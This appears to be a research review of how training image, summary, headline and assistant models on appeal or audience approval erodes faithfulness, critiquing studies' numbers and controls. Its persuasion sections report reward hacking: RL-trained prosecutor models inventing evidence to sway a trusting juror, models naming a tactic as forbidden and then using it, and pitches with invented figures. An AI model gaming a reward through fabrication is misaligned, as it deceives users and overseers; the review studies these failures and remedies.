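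The pairs were unbalanced, which inflates some of these percentages. Judging from CLIP's published accuracy and F1 score, the image made from the unattractive prompt was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. Always picking the uglier image, regardless of the prompt, would therefore have done very well. The area under the ROC curve is less sensitive to this imbalance; it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It was 0.89 for BLIP, 0.71 for PickScore, 0.53 for HPSv2.1 and 0.39 for HPSv3. The order is the same as for accuracy, and HPSv3 still did worse than guessing.

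A test with edited faces avoids most of this problem. Nano Banana made a picture of a happy person, then edited it to change the emotion and as little else as possible. Given a prompt for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher than the happy one in 19% of cases, and BLIP did so in 96%. For sadness, the figures were 44% and 95%.

The bias also appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures, mostly by skilled photographers, with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. For each one, a generator made an image of the same subject without the effect. HPSv3 scored both images against a prompt that specified the effect, and rated the generated one 5.9 points higher on average.

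The main experiment has other weaknesses. The same language model wrote the prompts and judged the images, so it may have favored images that matched its own interpretation of a vague phrase. Its judgments agreed with people's 92% of the time, excluding ties, but that check covered only 40 images. It also left out any images that might upset the raters, even though negative emotion was one of the qualities being tested. Finally, the prompts were designed to make beauty conflict with the request, so the results can't show how often ordinary users run into the problem.

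### Whether a pleasing default is good enough

Guo and colleagues argue that an average taste should not override what a particular user asked for. They compare the generators to a pineapple-sorting machine that throws out sour fruit even when a customer has ordered it. Dark or ugly images have uses in satire, protest and art about grief. They also worry about what they call "reversed alignment", in which people who keep receiving prettier pictures than they requested conclude that their own taste was wrong and drift towards the majority's.

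Guo and colleagues argue that nobody has to give up attractive images for the sake of the minority who want something else, because Nano Banana and GPT-Image already serve both groups. This answers the objection that a default look has to suit somebody and may as well suit most people. Many of the requested qualities could also be mistaken for technical faults that users normally want removed, but Guo and colleagues reply that only poor clarity is arguably a fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose.

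The case for a pleasing default is strong when the prompt doesn't specify a look, since someone who asks for "a street" and gets an attractive one still gets what they asked for. The case fails when the prompt says the street should be dim, because the look is then part of the request. A developer might still decide that such prompts are too rare to justify the expense of better training, which would be a commercial judgment about which users to serve. The claim about changing tastes is more speculative, since the experiments tested generators and reward models, not people.

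### Pressure at generation time

A system can become less faithful to the request without any change to the image generator itself. Image generators start from random noise, and Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) repeatedly adjusts that noise to raise a reward score. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO with several rewards, adjusting the noise 50 times for each image.

Zhai and colleagues' most vivid example uses a reward for darkness and a prompt that includes a white cat. DNO turned the image almost completely black, and the cat disappeared. They chose darkness, which isn't a measure of appeal, as a stress test because the failure is easy to see.

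DNO already limits how far the noise can move, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, instead penalizes changes in the images. It minimizes

loss = −reward + β × KL(images from the new noise ‖ images from the original noise),

using an approximation, because the exact KL divergence is too hard to calculate. In the same example, MIRA darkened the image and kept the cat. Over all 45 animal prompts, it raised average darkness from 0.09 to 0.89, compared with 1.04 for DNO, so most of the darkening was possible without blacking out the picture.

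The results for the aesthetic score are harder to interpret. DNO raised it from 5.37 to 9.04 and ended with a CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) of 22.96. MIRA had a better CLIPScore, 25.96, but raised the aesthetic score only to 5.65. Choosing the best of 50 images raised the aesthetic score to about 6.1. MIRA may therefore have stayed more faithful to the prompt largely because it optimized less, and a fair comparison would stop DNO at MIRA's aesthetic score.

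A hundred volunteers, who decided for themselves how to weigh faithfulness against looks, preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time. The figure was 56% when both methods used a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion XL, with HPSv2 as the reward. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so DNO's images may have strayed less from it.

### Training on several rewards at once

Some developers now reward prompt match and looks separately. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on an aesthetic reward and a prompt-match reward, and its developers credit the combination with improving both qualities. *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) describes four reward models, which cover prompt match, aesthetics, text in the image and naturalness. The prompt-match model turns each prompt into a weighted checklist before training and judges the image against every item. The one for text penalizes any visible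 lettering when the prompt isn't suited to it.

A generator trained on several rewards together usually scores slightly lower on each than one trained on that reward alone. *PromptRL* (2026) compares generators trained on a single reward with one trained on three. The single-reward generators scored 0.97 on GenEval, 0.98 on a test of text in images and 24.05 on PickScore, while the combined generator scored 0.93, 0.96 and 23.94. This comparison doesn't show how much, if at all, optimizing for appeal reduces faithfulness to the request, because that would require the GenEval score of the generator trained on PickScore alone.

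In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards, one at a time, and found that training on one reward could lower scores on others. CLIP and ICT mainly measure prompt match, and HPS and HP measure preference. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Training on HPS alone improved the HPS score over the original model's for 88% of prompts, but improved the CLIP score for only 37%.

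The usual remedy is to add the rewards together with fixed weights. Ba and colleagues object that this sets one target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. A generator pushed towards a score it can't reach honestly may find a trick that reaches it. Their method sets a target for each prompt:

1. The generator draws 50 images for the prompt, and each reward model scores them.
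2. The method keeps the images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one.
3. Training moves the scores of new images towards those of the images it kept, by the shortest overall route.
4. A vision-language model watches for early signs of distorted images and drops any reward that seems to cause them.

The experiment's last step removed the CLIP and HPS rewards. The finished generator beat the original on both remaining rewards for 48.0% of prompts. The figure was 36.2% for the best rival, which was trained on HP alone, and 29.5% for the best fixed weighting of all four rewards.

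That is an improvement in balance, but the method was scored on the two rewards it had trained on. When an image had to beat the original on all four, the success rate was 17.1%, against 13.7% for the best rival. The average CLIP score rose even though the score improved for only 43.6% of prompts, so large gains on some prompts must have outweighed small losses on others. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the new generator's to the original's 76% of the time. They considered both prompt fidelity and visual appeal, but the published result is a single win rate, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from images that followed the prompt more closely.

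## What optimizing for an audience has done to summaries, headlines and sales texts

When a text has to stay within a source, a scorer can check each claim against that source, so infidelity is easier to detect than in an image. People who rate a summary may also have the original, but shoppers and voters usually see only the pitch or the speech and can't make that check. The steepest rise in invented claims came in an experiment where the audience couldn't see the source.

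### Summaries trained on human choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of how far models can be optimized for people's preferences. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained language models to raise its score, varying the KL penalty to control the strength of optimization. Light optimization produced summaries people liked better. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people judged worse.

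That is over-optimization, but it doesn't prove that appeal crowded out faithfulness, because people gave one overall preference that mixed faithfulness with other qualities. The team also had raters score accuracy, coverage and coherence separately for its main models, which were trained on preferences with moderate optimization pressure. Their summaries scored higher on all three than summaries from models trained only on human-written examples, most clearly on coverage.

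Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) later reused these human choices in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, which compared several versions of GPT-J, an older open model. They measured faithfulness with two automatic checkers, AlignScore, which is entailment-based, and FactCC, an earlier one. Higher scores are better on both.

| Version of GPT-J | AlignScore | FactCC |
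|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written summaries | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| The same, with extra training of that kind | 87.3 | 61.5 |
| Trained further on human choices, with DPO | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Trained further on human choices, with reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 54.4 |

The second row is a rough control. Extra training on human-written summaries lowered both scores about as much as DPO did, so the DPO result is no evidence of crowding out. Reinforcement learning lowered AlignScore by six points, three times as much as the control did. But Choi and colleagues took that version already trained from a public site, so its training differed in more than the reward.

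Ye and colleagues found that AlignScore fell for all three models they tested with human preference training on Reddit posts. BART, a small model from before the chatbot era, fell from 84.9 to 73.1, GPT-J from 89.6 to 81.5, and LLaMA 3.2 from 91.4 to 90.2. Their preference-trained GPT-J is the same public model that Choi and colleagues used, so that result repeats a measurement rather than adding a new training run. The FactCC results for that model conflict. Ye and colleagues report a rise from 30.9 to 34.1, while Choi and colleagues report a fall of about ten points. The evidence for a loss of faithfulness therefore comes mostly from AlignScore, and it is stronger for reinforcement learning than for DPO.

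Preference training could also have contributed to the overgeneralized science summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee documented in 2025, where newer models tended to do worse than older ones. But their study does not isolate appeal as the cause.

### Summaries trained for consistency

Developers can train for faithfulness directly. Ye and colleagues did this by using DPO on the pairs of summaries that their two automatic scores had ranked the same way. On Reddit posts, all four models ended with an AlignScore between 90.9 and 94.2. On BBC articles, BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6, about what the much larger LLaMA 3.2 scored before this training. AlignScore was not used to choose the pairs, so it is less likely that the models had only learned to do well on the two scores that were.

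The gain came with a drop in overall preference. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of 500 Reddit posts and chose the consistency-trained model's summary over the preference-trained model's only 39% to 43% of the time. Its instructions listed factuality alongside informativeness, coherence and legibility. When prompted for reasons, it favoured more detailed summaries. Ye and colleagues call that detail excessive and say their own models reduced the risk of error by leaving some of it out. But omitting detail is an easy way to make a summary more faithful, and AlignScore doesn't measure whether the omitted detail was padding or something the user wanted.

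Choi and colleagues' own method shows what can result from this shortcut. The model writes one summary by beam search, which looks for the most probable wording, and another by random sampling. DPO then trains it to prefer the first. One round raised GPT-J's AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6 without any human ratings. Over three rounds, faithfulness kept improving, but the summaries copied more and more of the source. In one example, the third-round summary was almost the same as the post's title.

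Human raters in this study cared about faithfulness, at least when the difference was large. Choi and colleagues picked 100 pairs of summaries, each with one from their method and one from DPO on human choices. In every pair, one summary had an AlignScore above 0.5 and the other had a score of 0.5 or below. People preferred the higher-scoring summary in 69 pairs. Raters may still miss smaller errors, especially in confident prose, as Hosking and colleagues found.

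A reward can also combine faithfulness with other qualities. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained a model to summarize conversations between several people. Its reward adds up four parts:

reward = 1 × BERTScore + 0.5 × ROUGE + 0.3 × length + 1 × principles.

The last part is a rating against written principles, weighted 40% for coverage of key information, 30% for correct reading of implied attitudes and motives, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. On a set of English chat conversations, Mei and colleagues report gains in faithfulness and in preference as measured by a separate reward model. They report ROUGE and BERTScore results about level with those of strong competing methods.

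The cause of this joint gain is hard to identify. If all parts of the reward use the same scale, faithfulness makes up only about 7% of the total weight. The team had also trained the model to reason about who said what before writing the summary, which may have helped as much as the reward.

### Headlines that people want to click

Researchers working on headlines recognized the conflict early. Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, warned that faithfulness "may sometimes conflict with attractiveness" and tried to balance the two. Their system picks a sentence from a news article and rewrites it as a headline. The reward is

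reward = ROUGE-L(new headline, published headline) + predicted popularity(new headline).

A model trained to predict popularity classified headlines by whether their stories had drawn more comments than the median. It was right about 65% of the time.

In a survey, 73 people said which of two headlines they would click. They chose the new system's headline 236 times (63.1%) and one from a similar system without the popularity reward 138 times (36.9%). The paper's abstract reports 71.03% for human-rated attractiveness, which seems to be the relative gain, since 236 is about 71% more than 138. Participants also compared the headlines with a human-written summary of the article, and marked the new system's as relevant 77 times and the other system's 74 times. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 30.3 to 29.5.

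Appeal therefore rose with no measurable loss of relevance, in a fairly well-matched comparison. But relevance is a lenient test. For an article about luggage and handbags decorated with weapons, drugs and body parts, the system wrote a headline that included the words "Designers create naked women and abandoned babies into their ranges". A reader could call that relevant without knowing whether the article supports it. The study didn't check each headline's claims against the article, which would have been a stricter test.

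The popularity predictor is also a doubtful measure of appeal. It rated 44% of the system's headlines as attractive but only 25% of the published ones, even though editors at large news sites presumably have some skill at attracting readers. The survey is better evidence that people found the new headlines more appealing.

A more recent method tries to make headlines engaging while avoiding clickbait. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that the two use the same devices in different strengths. For example, a headline can leave some details for the article, or it can hide the essential fact to force a click. Their system adjusts the language model's choice of each next word:

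adjusted score = log-probability + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait.

One small model estimates engagement, another estimates clickbait, and an editor can set the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. The paper gives only examples of the results and leaves human evaluation to future work.

Those examples suggest that a headline can be restrained in style without being faithful. With the clickbait control on, "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and hints at waste. Another rewritten headline, for a story about a gambling boom in Venezuela, described a "Frenzied Quest for Luck" without mentioning gambling. Neither weight in the formula depends on whether the headline matches the article. Aperstein and colleagues say that the controlled headlines stay more faithful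 to the original, but they would need a third term or a separate check to ensure this.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directly on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay true to the source.

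The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, based on short biographies. Each character saw two messages written from the same source, commented on them and chose one. The characters did not see the source, so an invented selling point looked the same to them as a real one.

El and Zou trained each model in two ways. One fine-tuned it on the messages that most of the audience chose, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for problems. In the election and social media tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that the source didn't contain. This is a narrow but clear test of source faithfulness. In the sales task, GPT-4o checked whether the pitch promoted or excused unfair or deceptive practices, which is a less precise test.

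The table gives each trained model's win rate against its original version and the share of messages flagged before and after training.

| Task and model | Trained on | Win rate | Flagged messages | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57% |
| | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +6% |
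| | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22% |
| | Choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139% |
| | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
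| Social media, Llama | Choices | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −15% |
| | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

The relative changes look alarming partly because the starting rates are low. The 57% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. The clearest loss is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to about 49. The inventions can be small. One source article reported that a bombing killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. In sales, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't name the material.

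Two results fit the theory poorly. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated readers, yet the share with invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by half, but the win rate barely changed.

The paper's abstract pairs figures from different training runs, which makes some of the trade-offs look neater than they were. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are from Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on choices alone, which raised deception by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from training on choices and comments. For elections, the abstract's 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. In that Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populist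 language by 8.5%. The social media figures do come from a single run.

El and Zou also checked for populist language and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Both became more common in every run with this audience. The share of Qwen's speeches with populist language, for example, rose from 26.7% to 30.0% after training on choices. Neither is in itself unfaithful to the source, since a candidate's biography may be populist too.

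The link between winning over an audience and making things up was weaker when El and Zou repeated the training with a second audience, simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Average gains in sales and votes were larger than with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales again rose in all four runs, by 6% to 47%. But the use of invented numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and in social media posts the change ranged from a 25% fall to a 77% rise. El and Zou accept in an appendix that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of problem, which is a fairer summary than the paper's conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment".

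The gain in appeal seems to carry over to people. In a survey, 38 participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulation. The reported significance is too strong because it treats every answer as independent, although the same people judged many pairs and there were only 49 products.

The experiment lacks a matched control, such as a copy of each model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. El and Zou ran each check three times, but on messages from the same trained model, not from separate training runs.

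### Persuasion with a fixed set of evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present."

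After each turn, the juror stated its probability of guilt. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising it:

reward = final belief − initial belief + a small bonus for correct formatting.

Being convinced by a speech isn't quite the same as liking it, but both rewards depend only on the audience's reaction. One kind of juror was neutral and started with a 50% belief in guilt, while the other was stubborn, started at 10% and was told to change its mind reluctantly.

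Fabrication is easy to define because the evidence is fixed. Another model compared the prosecutor's arguments with the numbered list, much as in claim-level checking, and counted each specific fact that was on neither the list nor the charge sheet, such as a named person, object, document, date or number. It didn't count unjustified conclusions or distortions of real evidence, which had their own category. On a sample of 30 trials, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts across all the kinds of misconduct the study tracked.

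Before training, the average gain in the stubborn juror's belief was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. After 100 training steps, it was 0.86 for both. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained Qwen3-4B fabricated something in nearly every trial against the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials against the neutral one. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, it invented a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the court's records end in 1913.

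The models also made up more on tasks they weren't trained on, when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist giving advice. Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications on these tasks more than doubled.

### Why the reward favoured fabrication

To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials by the untrained models, using 42 persuasion strategies that ranged from logical appeal to threats. A plain correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would mislead, because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better speeches. They therefore removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt:

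adjusted correlation = corr(x − α − β, y − α′ − β′).

Here x is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 otherwise, and y is the juror's final belief. The terms α and α′ are the effects of the model and prompt on x and y, and β and β′ are the effects of the case.

False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly linked to higher belief, and training increased all three. But honest strategies such as logical appeal were also linked to higher belief. Training rewarded whatever worked, honest or not, and inventing a witness is probably easier than finding a better argument in the same evidence.

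The juror's instructions made this worse. They stated that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true, so the juror had no reason to doubt an invented confession. Real readers sometimes trust a source in the same way, but they can also look things up. A sceptical juror with access to the evidence list would probably have given fabrication a much lower reward. The size of the increase is therefore specific to an audience that trusts the source and can't check its claims.

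Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a fact about the case. Models with more training accepted more of these false claims, even though the inventions became easier to recognize as training went on. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it.

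### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. The simplest was guidance, a prompt listing 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies. Before any reinforcement learning, it reduced the number of different forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one.

Fine-tuning on 614 clean examples, trials in which the prosecutor used no forbidden strategy, helped more. The reductions were 45% and 16% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the examples, and 19% and 27% when each model wrote its own. But the forbidden strategies quickly returned once training for belief began. Some models noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it.

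Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy the prosecutor used in a trial and trained for 200 steps. The table compares this with training on belief alone. The last two rows include both the guidance and the penalty.

| Training | Forbidden strategies, 4B / 8B | Gain in belief, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief alone | up more than 25% / up more than 25% | +76% / +132% |
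| Guidance and penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The full combination gave the best balance. Its results were comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and a test with Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern. The effect of clean examples alone didn't last, but they seem to have given the penalized models better honest arguments to build on. Examples the models had written themselves added little once the penalty was in place.

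These runs also include a comparison that El and Zou's experiment lacks. Models with the same guidance and starting point returned to forbidden strategies when the reward was belief alone, and used far fewer when it included the penalty. Extra training can't explain that difference, so the reward must account for most of it. The models trained with the penalty were also less persuasive, so some of the appeal had depended on the misconduct.

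The penalty worked better against pressure on the juror than against distortion of the evidence, possibly because it counts each forbidden strategy only once per trial. A prosecutor who has invented one witness is penalized 0.3 and can add five more fabrications with no further penalty. Penalizing each unsupported claim would close this loophole, though Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

Researchers tested whether a model that is better at recognizing fabrications commits fewer of them. With added training, the models became almost perfect at telling real evidence from invented evidence. Yet they used about as many forbidden strategies as models without that training, because the reward still depended only on what the juror believed.

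## What optimizing for approval has done to assistant responses

An assistant's reply often has no source text to check it against, so the most direct test of its fidelity is whether it follows the user's instructions. Several teams have trained assistants on preference scores and then counted how many instructions the assistants broke. After the training, some models followed instructions worse and others better. An assistant trained for approval may also learn to flatter users, which can please them without breaking any instruction.

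### One model, several kinds of feedback

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for training a small open assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote pairs of replies to real user requests, and they used each kind of feedback to pick the better reply in each pair. They then kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest difference and used DPO to train the model towards the chosen replies.

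Two of the sources were preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Two others used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each reply, either with a single score or with separate ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The fifth was the team's weighted checklist. The team also trained a version to imitate the larger model's replies, without choosing between replies.

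AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, serves here as the measure of appeal, although its judge also sees the request. The other columns measure instruction following.

| Training | AlpacaEval | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 41.5 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 38.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
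| Judge, four ratings | 38.7 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Judge, one score | 33.4 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 76.1 |
| Checklists | 37.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Imitation | 33.3 | 64.1 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

Skywork produced the largest gain in appeal, but the model lost 4.5 points on strict IFEval and 3.2 on FollowBench. Longer replies probably account for about half of the gain, since the win rate rose 11.3 points without adjusting for length and 5.3 with the adjustment.

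The same model gained 3.9 points on InFoBench, so it did not get worse at following instructions in general. Its losses were largest on simpler requests. Its InFoBench score rose from 76.0 to 82.4 on the harder set and fell from 82.7 to 81.0 on the easier one. On FollowBench, its score fell most on requests with a single added constraint, from 87.4 to 79.6, and barely changed on those with five.

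Part of the loss may come from how the replies are presented. The Skywork version did slightly better than the original model under loose IFEval scoring, so many of its strict failures were probably replies that followed the instruction but added a greeting, a sign-off or bold text. Such additions are easier to fix than a misunderstood request.

### Which instructions suffered

FollowBench sorts its constraints by type. The table gives the share of test items on which the reply met every constraint.

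| Type of constraint | Original model | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 60.0 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Style | 87.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Situation | 78.1 | 74.7 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Content | 60.0 | 52.8 | 58.4 | 66.4 |

With both preference reward models, responses followed format and style constraints slightly better, but situation and content constraints worse. A content constraint narrows what counts as an answer. For example, a user who asks how recent economic data could affect the US Federal Reserve's next decision might add that the answer should consider inflation. A reader can see at a glance whether a reply has headings, but has to check the request to notice that the reply never discusses inflation.

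The fall in content score from 60.0 to 52.8 could easily be chance, however. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests 125 test items, so the fall would amount to nine replies.

Training on a preference score can reward something other than following the request, as one pair of replies shows. A user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", and both replies were correct sentences about a forest. The checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0. Because the team kept the pairs with the largest score differences, a pair like this could enter the Skywork training data, where it would only train the model to prefer certain wording.

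Skywork was nevertheless better than the checklists at predicting which reply people prefer. On the difficult chat questions of RewardBench, which tests this, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist score. A developer who chose between the two rewards by how accurately they predicted preferences would have picked Skywork, which lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench more.

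### What the comparison says about the cause

The checklist version used the same starting model and training method as the Skywork version but lost nothing on any of the three instruction tests, so the choice of reward made a difference. The checklist version also gained 5.6 points on Arena-Hard after style control, compared with 7.5 for Skywork, so most of Skywork's improvement was available without the loss on instruction tests.

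But several versions lost fidelity without becoming more appealing. Training with the single-score judge lowered strict IFEval by 3.6 points, and imitation lowered it by 8.4, nearly twice as much as Skywork did. Both also lowered AlpacaEval. Even training on checklists reduced strict IFEval, to 69.5, when the larger model had written the checklists from the request without first looking at flawed answers. This model seems to have lost some precision under many kinds of further training.

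Whether Skywork's loss counts as crowding out depends on the control. On strict IFEval, Skywork did worse than the checklists, about as badly as the single-score judge, and better than imitation. On FollowBench it did worse than every other version, which is stronger evidence against Skywork. The right control would have been a copy trained on randomly chosen replies, but the team did not train one. They also mention moderate variation between trained models on IFEval, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

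The case for checklist rewards also has a weakness. Viswanathan and colleagues describe theirs as the only method that improved every benchmark, but on IFEval the improvement was mainly in the loose score, and the strict score rose by only 0.1. The score on content constraints improved only when the grading system used both the judge and the checking programs. When the team used either one alone, that score ended below the original model's.

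### When preference training helps, and when constraints crowd out appeal

Pyatkin and colleagues report the opposite result for Tülu 3, an open assistant whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Pyatkin's group also trained it further, rewarding it only for meeting constraints that a program can check.

| Version of Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
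|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then trained on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then trained on constraints and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Preference training nearly tripled Tülu's AlpacaEval score and raised its IFEval score by 8.3 points. Tülu and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from almost the same IFEval score, so a weaker starting point probably doesn't explain Tülu's gains. A better explanation may be that Qwen had already been through this kind of training and Tülu had not. Tülu's preference data may also have rewarded fidelity more than Skywork did, since Pyatkin and colleagues list Tülu 3 among the models whose developers generated data aimed specifically at precise instructions.

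Training on constraints alone then raised IFEval to 92.2 and cut AlpacaEval by 12.2 points. The replies lost appeal and probably also some fidelity to the task, because AlpacaEval's judge would also mark down a reply that neglects the task. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the tension between constraint and task with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to keep the rule but write a worse recipe.

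Their remedy adds a preference reward model to the constraint reward. If V is the reward for constraints and S the preference score, the final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7, 
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7, 
F = V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is about the average preference score. With V = 1, a reply that scores above the threshold gets a reward of 2, and one that doesn't gets 0.5. A reply that meets no constraint gets no reward whatever its preference score, so the model cannot make up for ignoring the constraints by writing appealing replies. This version kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score and almost half of the gain on IFEval, but only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. The team reports results for this version after 1,100 training steps, while their runs averaged about 2,000, so some of the difference may come from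 shorter training.

The training method also mattered. The team ran DPO on the preference-trained model, using pairs in which the chosen reply met every constraint and the rejected reply broke at least one. The model's IFEval score fell from 81.1 to 79.7. Reinforcement learning on the same requests and constraints raised it to 89.7. If DPO can fail to improve IFEval even when every chosen reply follows the constraints better than the rejected one, the losses Viswanathan and colleagues found may be partly due to DPO itself.

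### Appeal or the size of the change

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 8B with two algorithms, using the same preference reward model, requests and settings for both.

Both algorithms compare the probability of each word before and after an update. Let r be the new probability divided by the old one, and A the advantage, meaning how much better the reply scored than another reply to the same request. The standard algorithm, RLOO, maximizes

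min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. The new algorithm, CFPO, maximizes

r × A − (|A| / 2ε) × (r − 1)².

Suppose A is 1 and ε is 0.2. Under RLOO, the objective is 1.2 when r is 1.2 and still 1.2 when r is 1.5, so it does nothing to reverse an update that overshoots. Under CFPO, the objective is 1.1 when r is 1.2 and falls to about 0.88 when r is 1.5.

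| Version | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| RLOO | 21.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 |

RLOO and CFPO made the model about equally popular on Arena-Hard and raw AlpacaEval, but RLOO lowered its IFEval score by 12.6 points and CFPO lowered it by 4.0. About two thirds of the loss under RLOO was therefore avoidable while keeping roughly the same appeal. Removing the KL penalty made the IFEval loss larger with both algorithms and did little to increase appeal.

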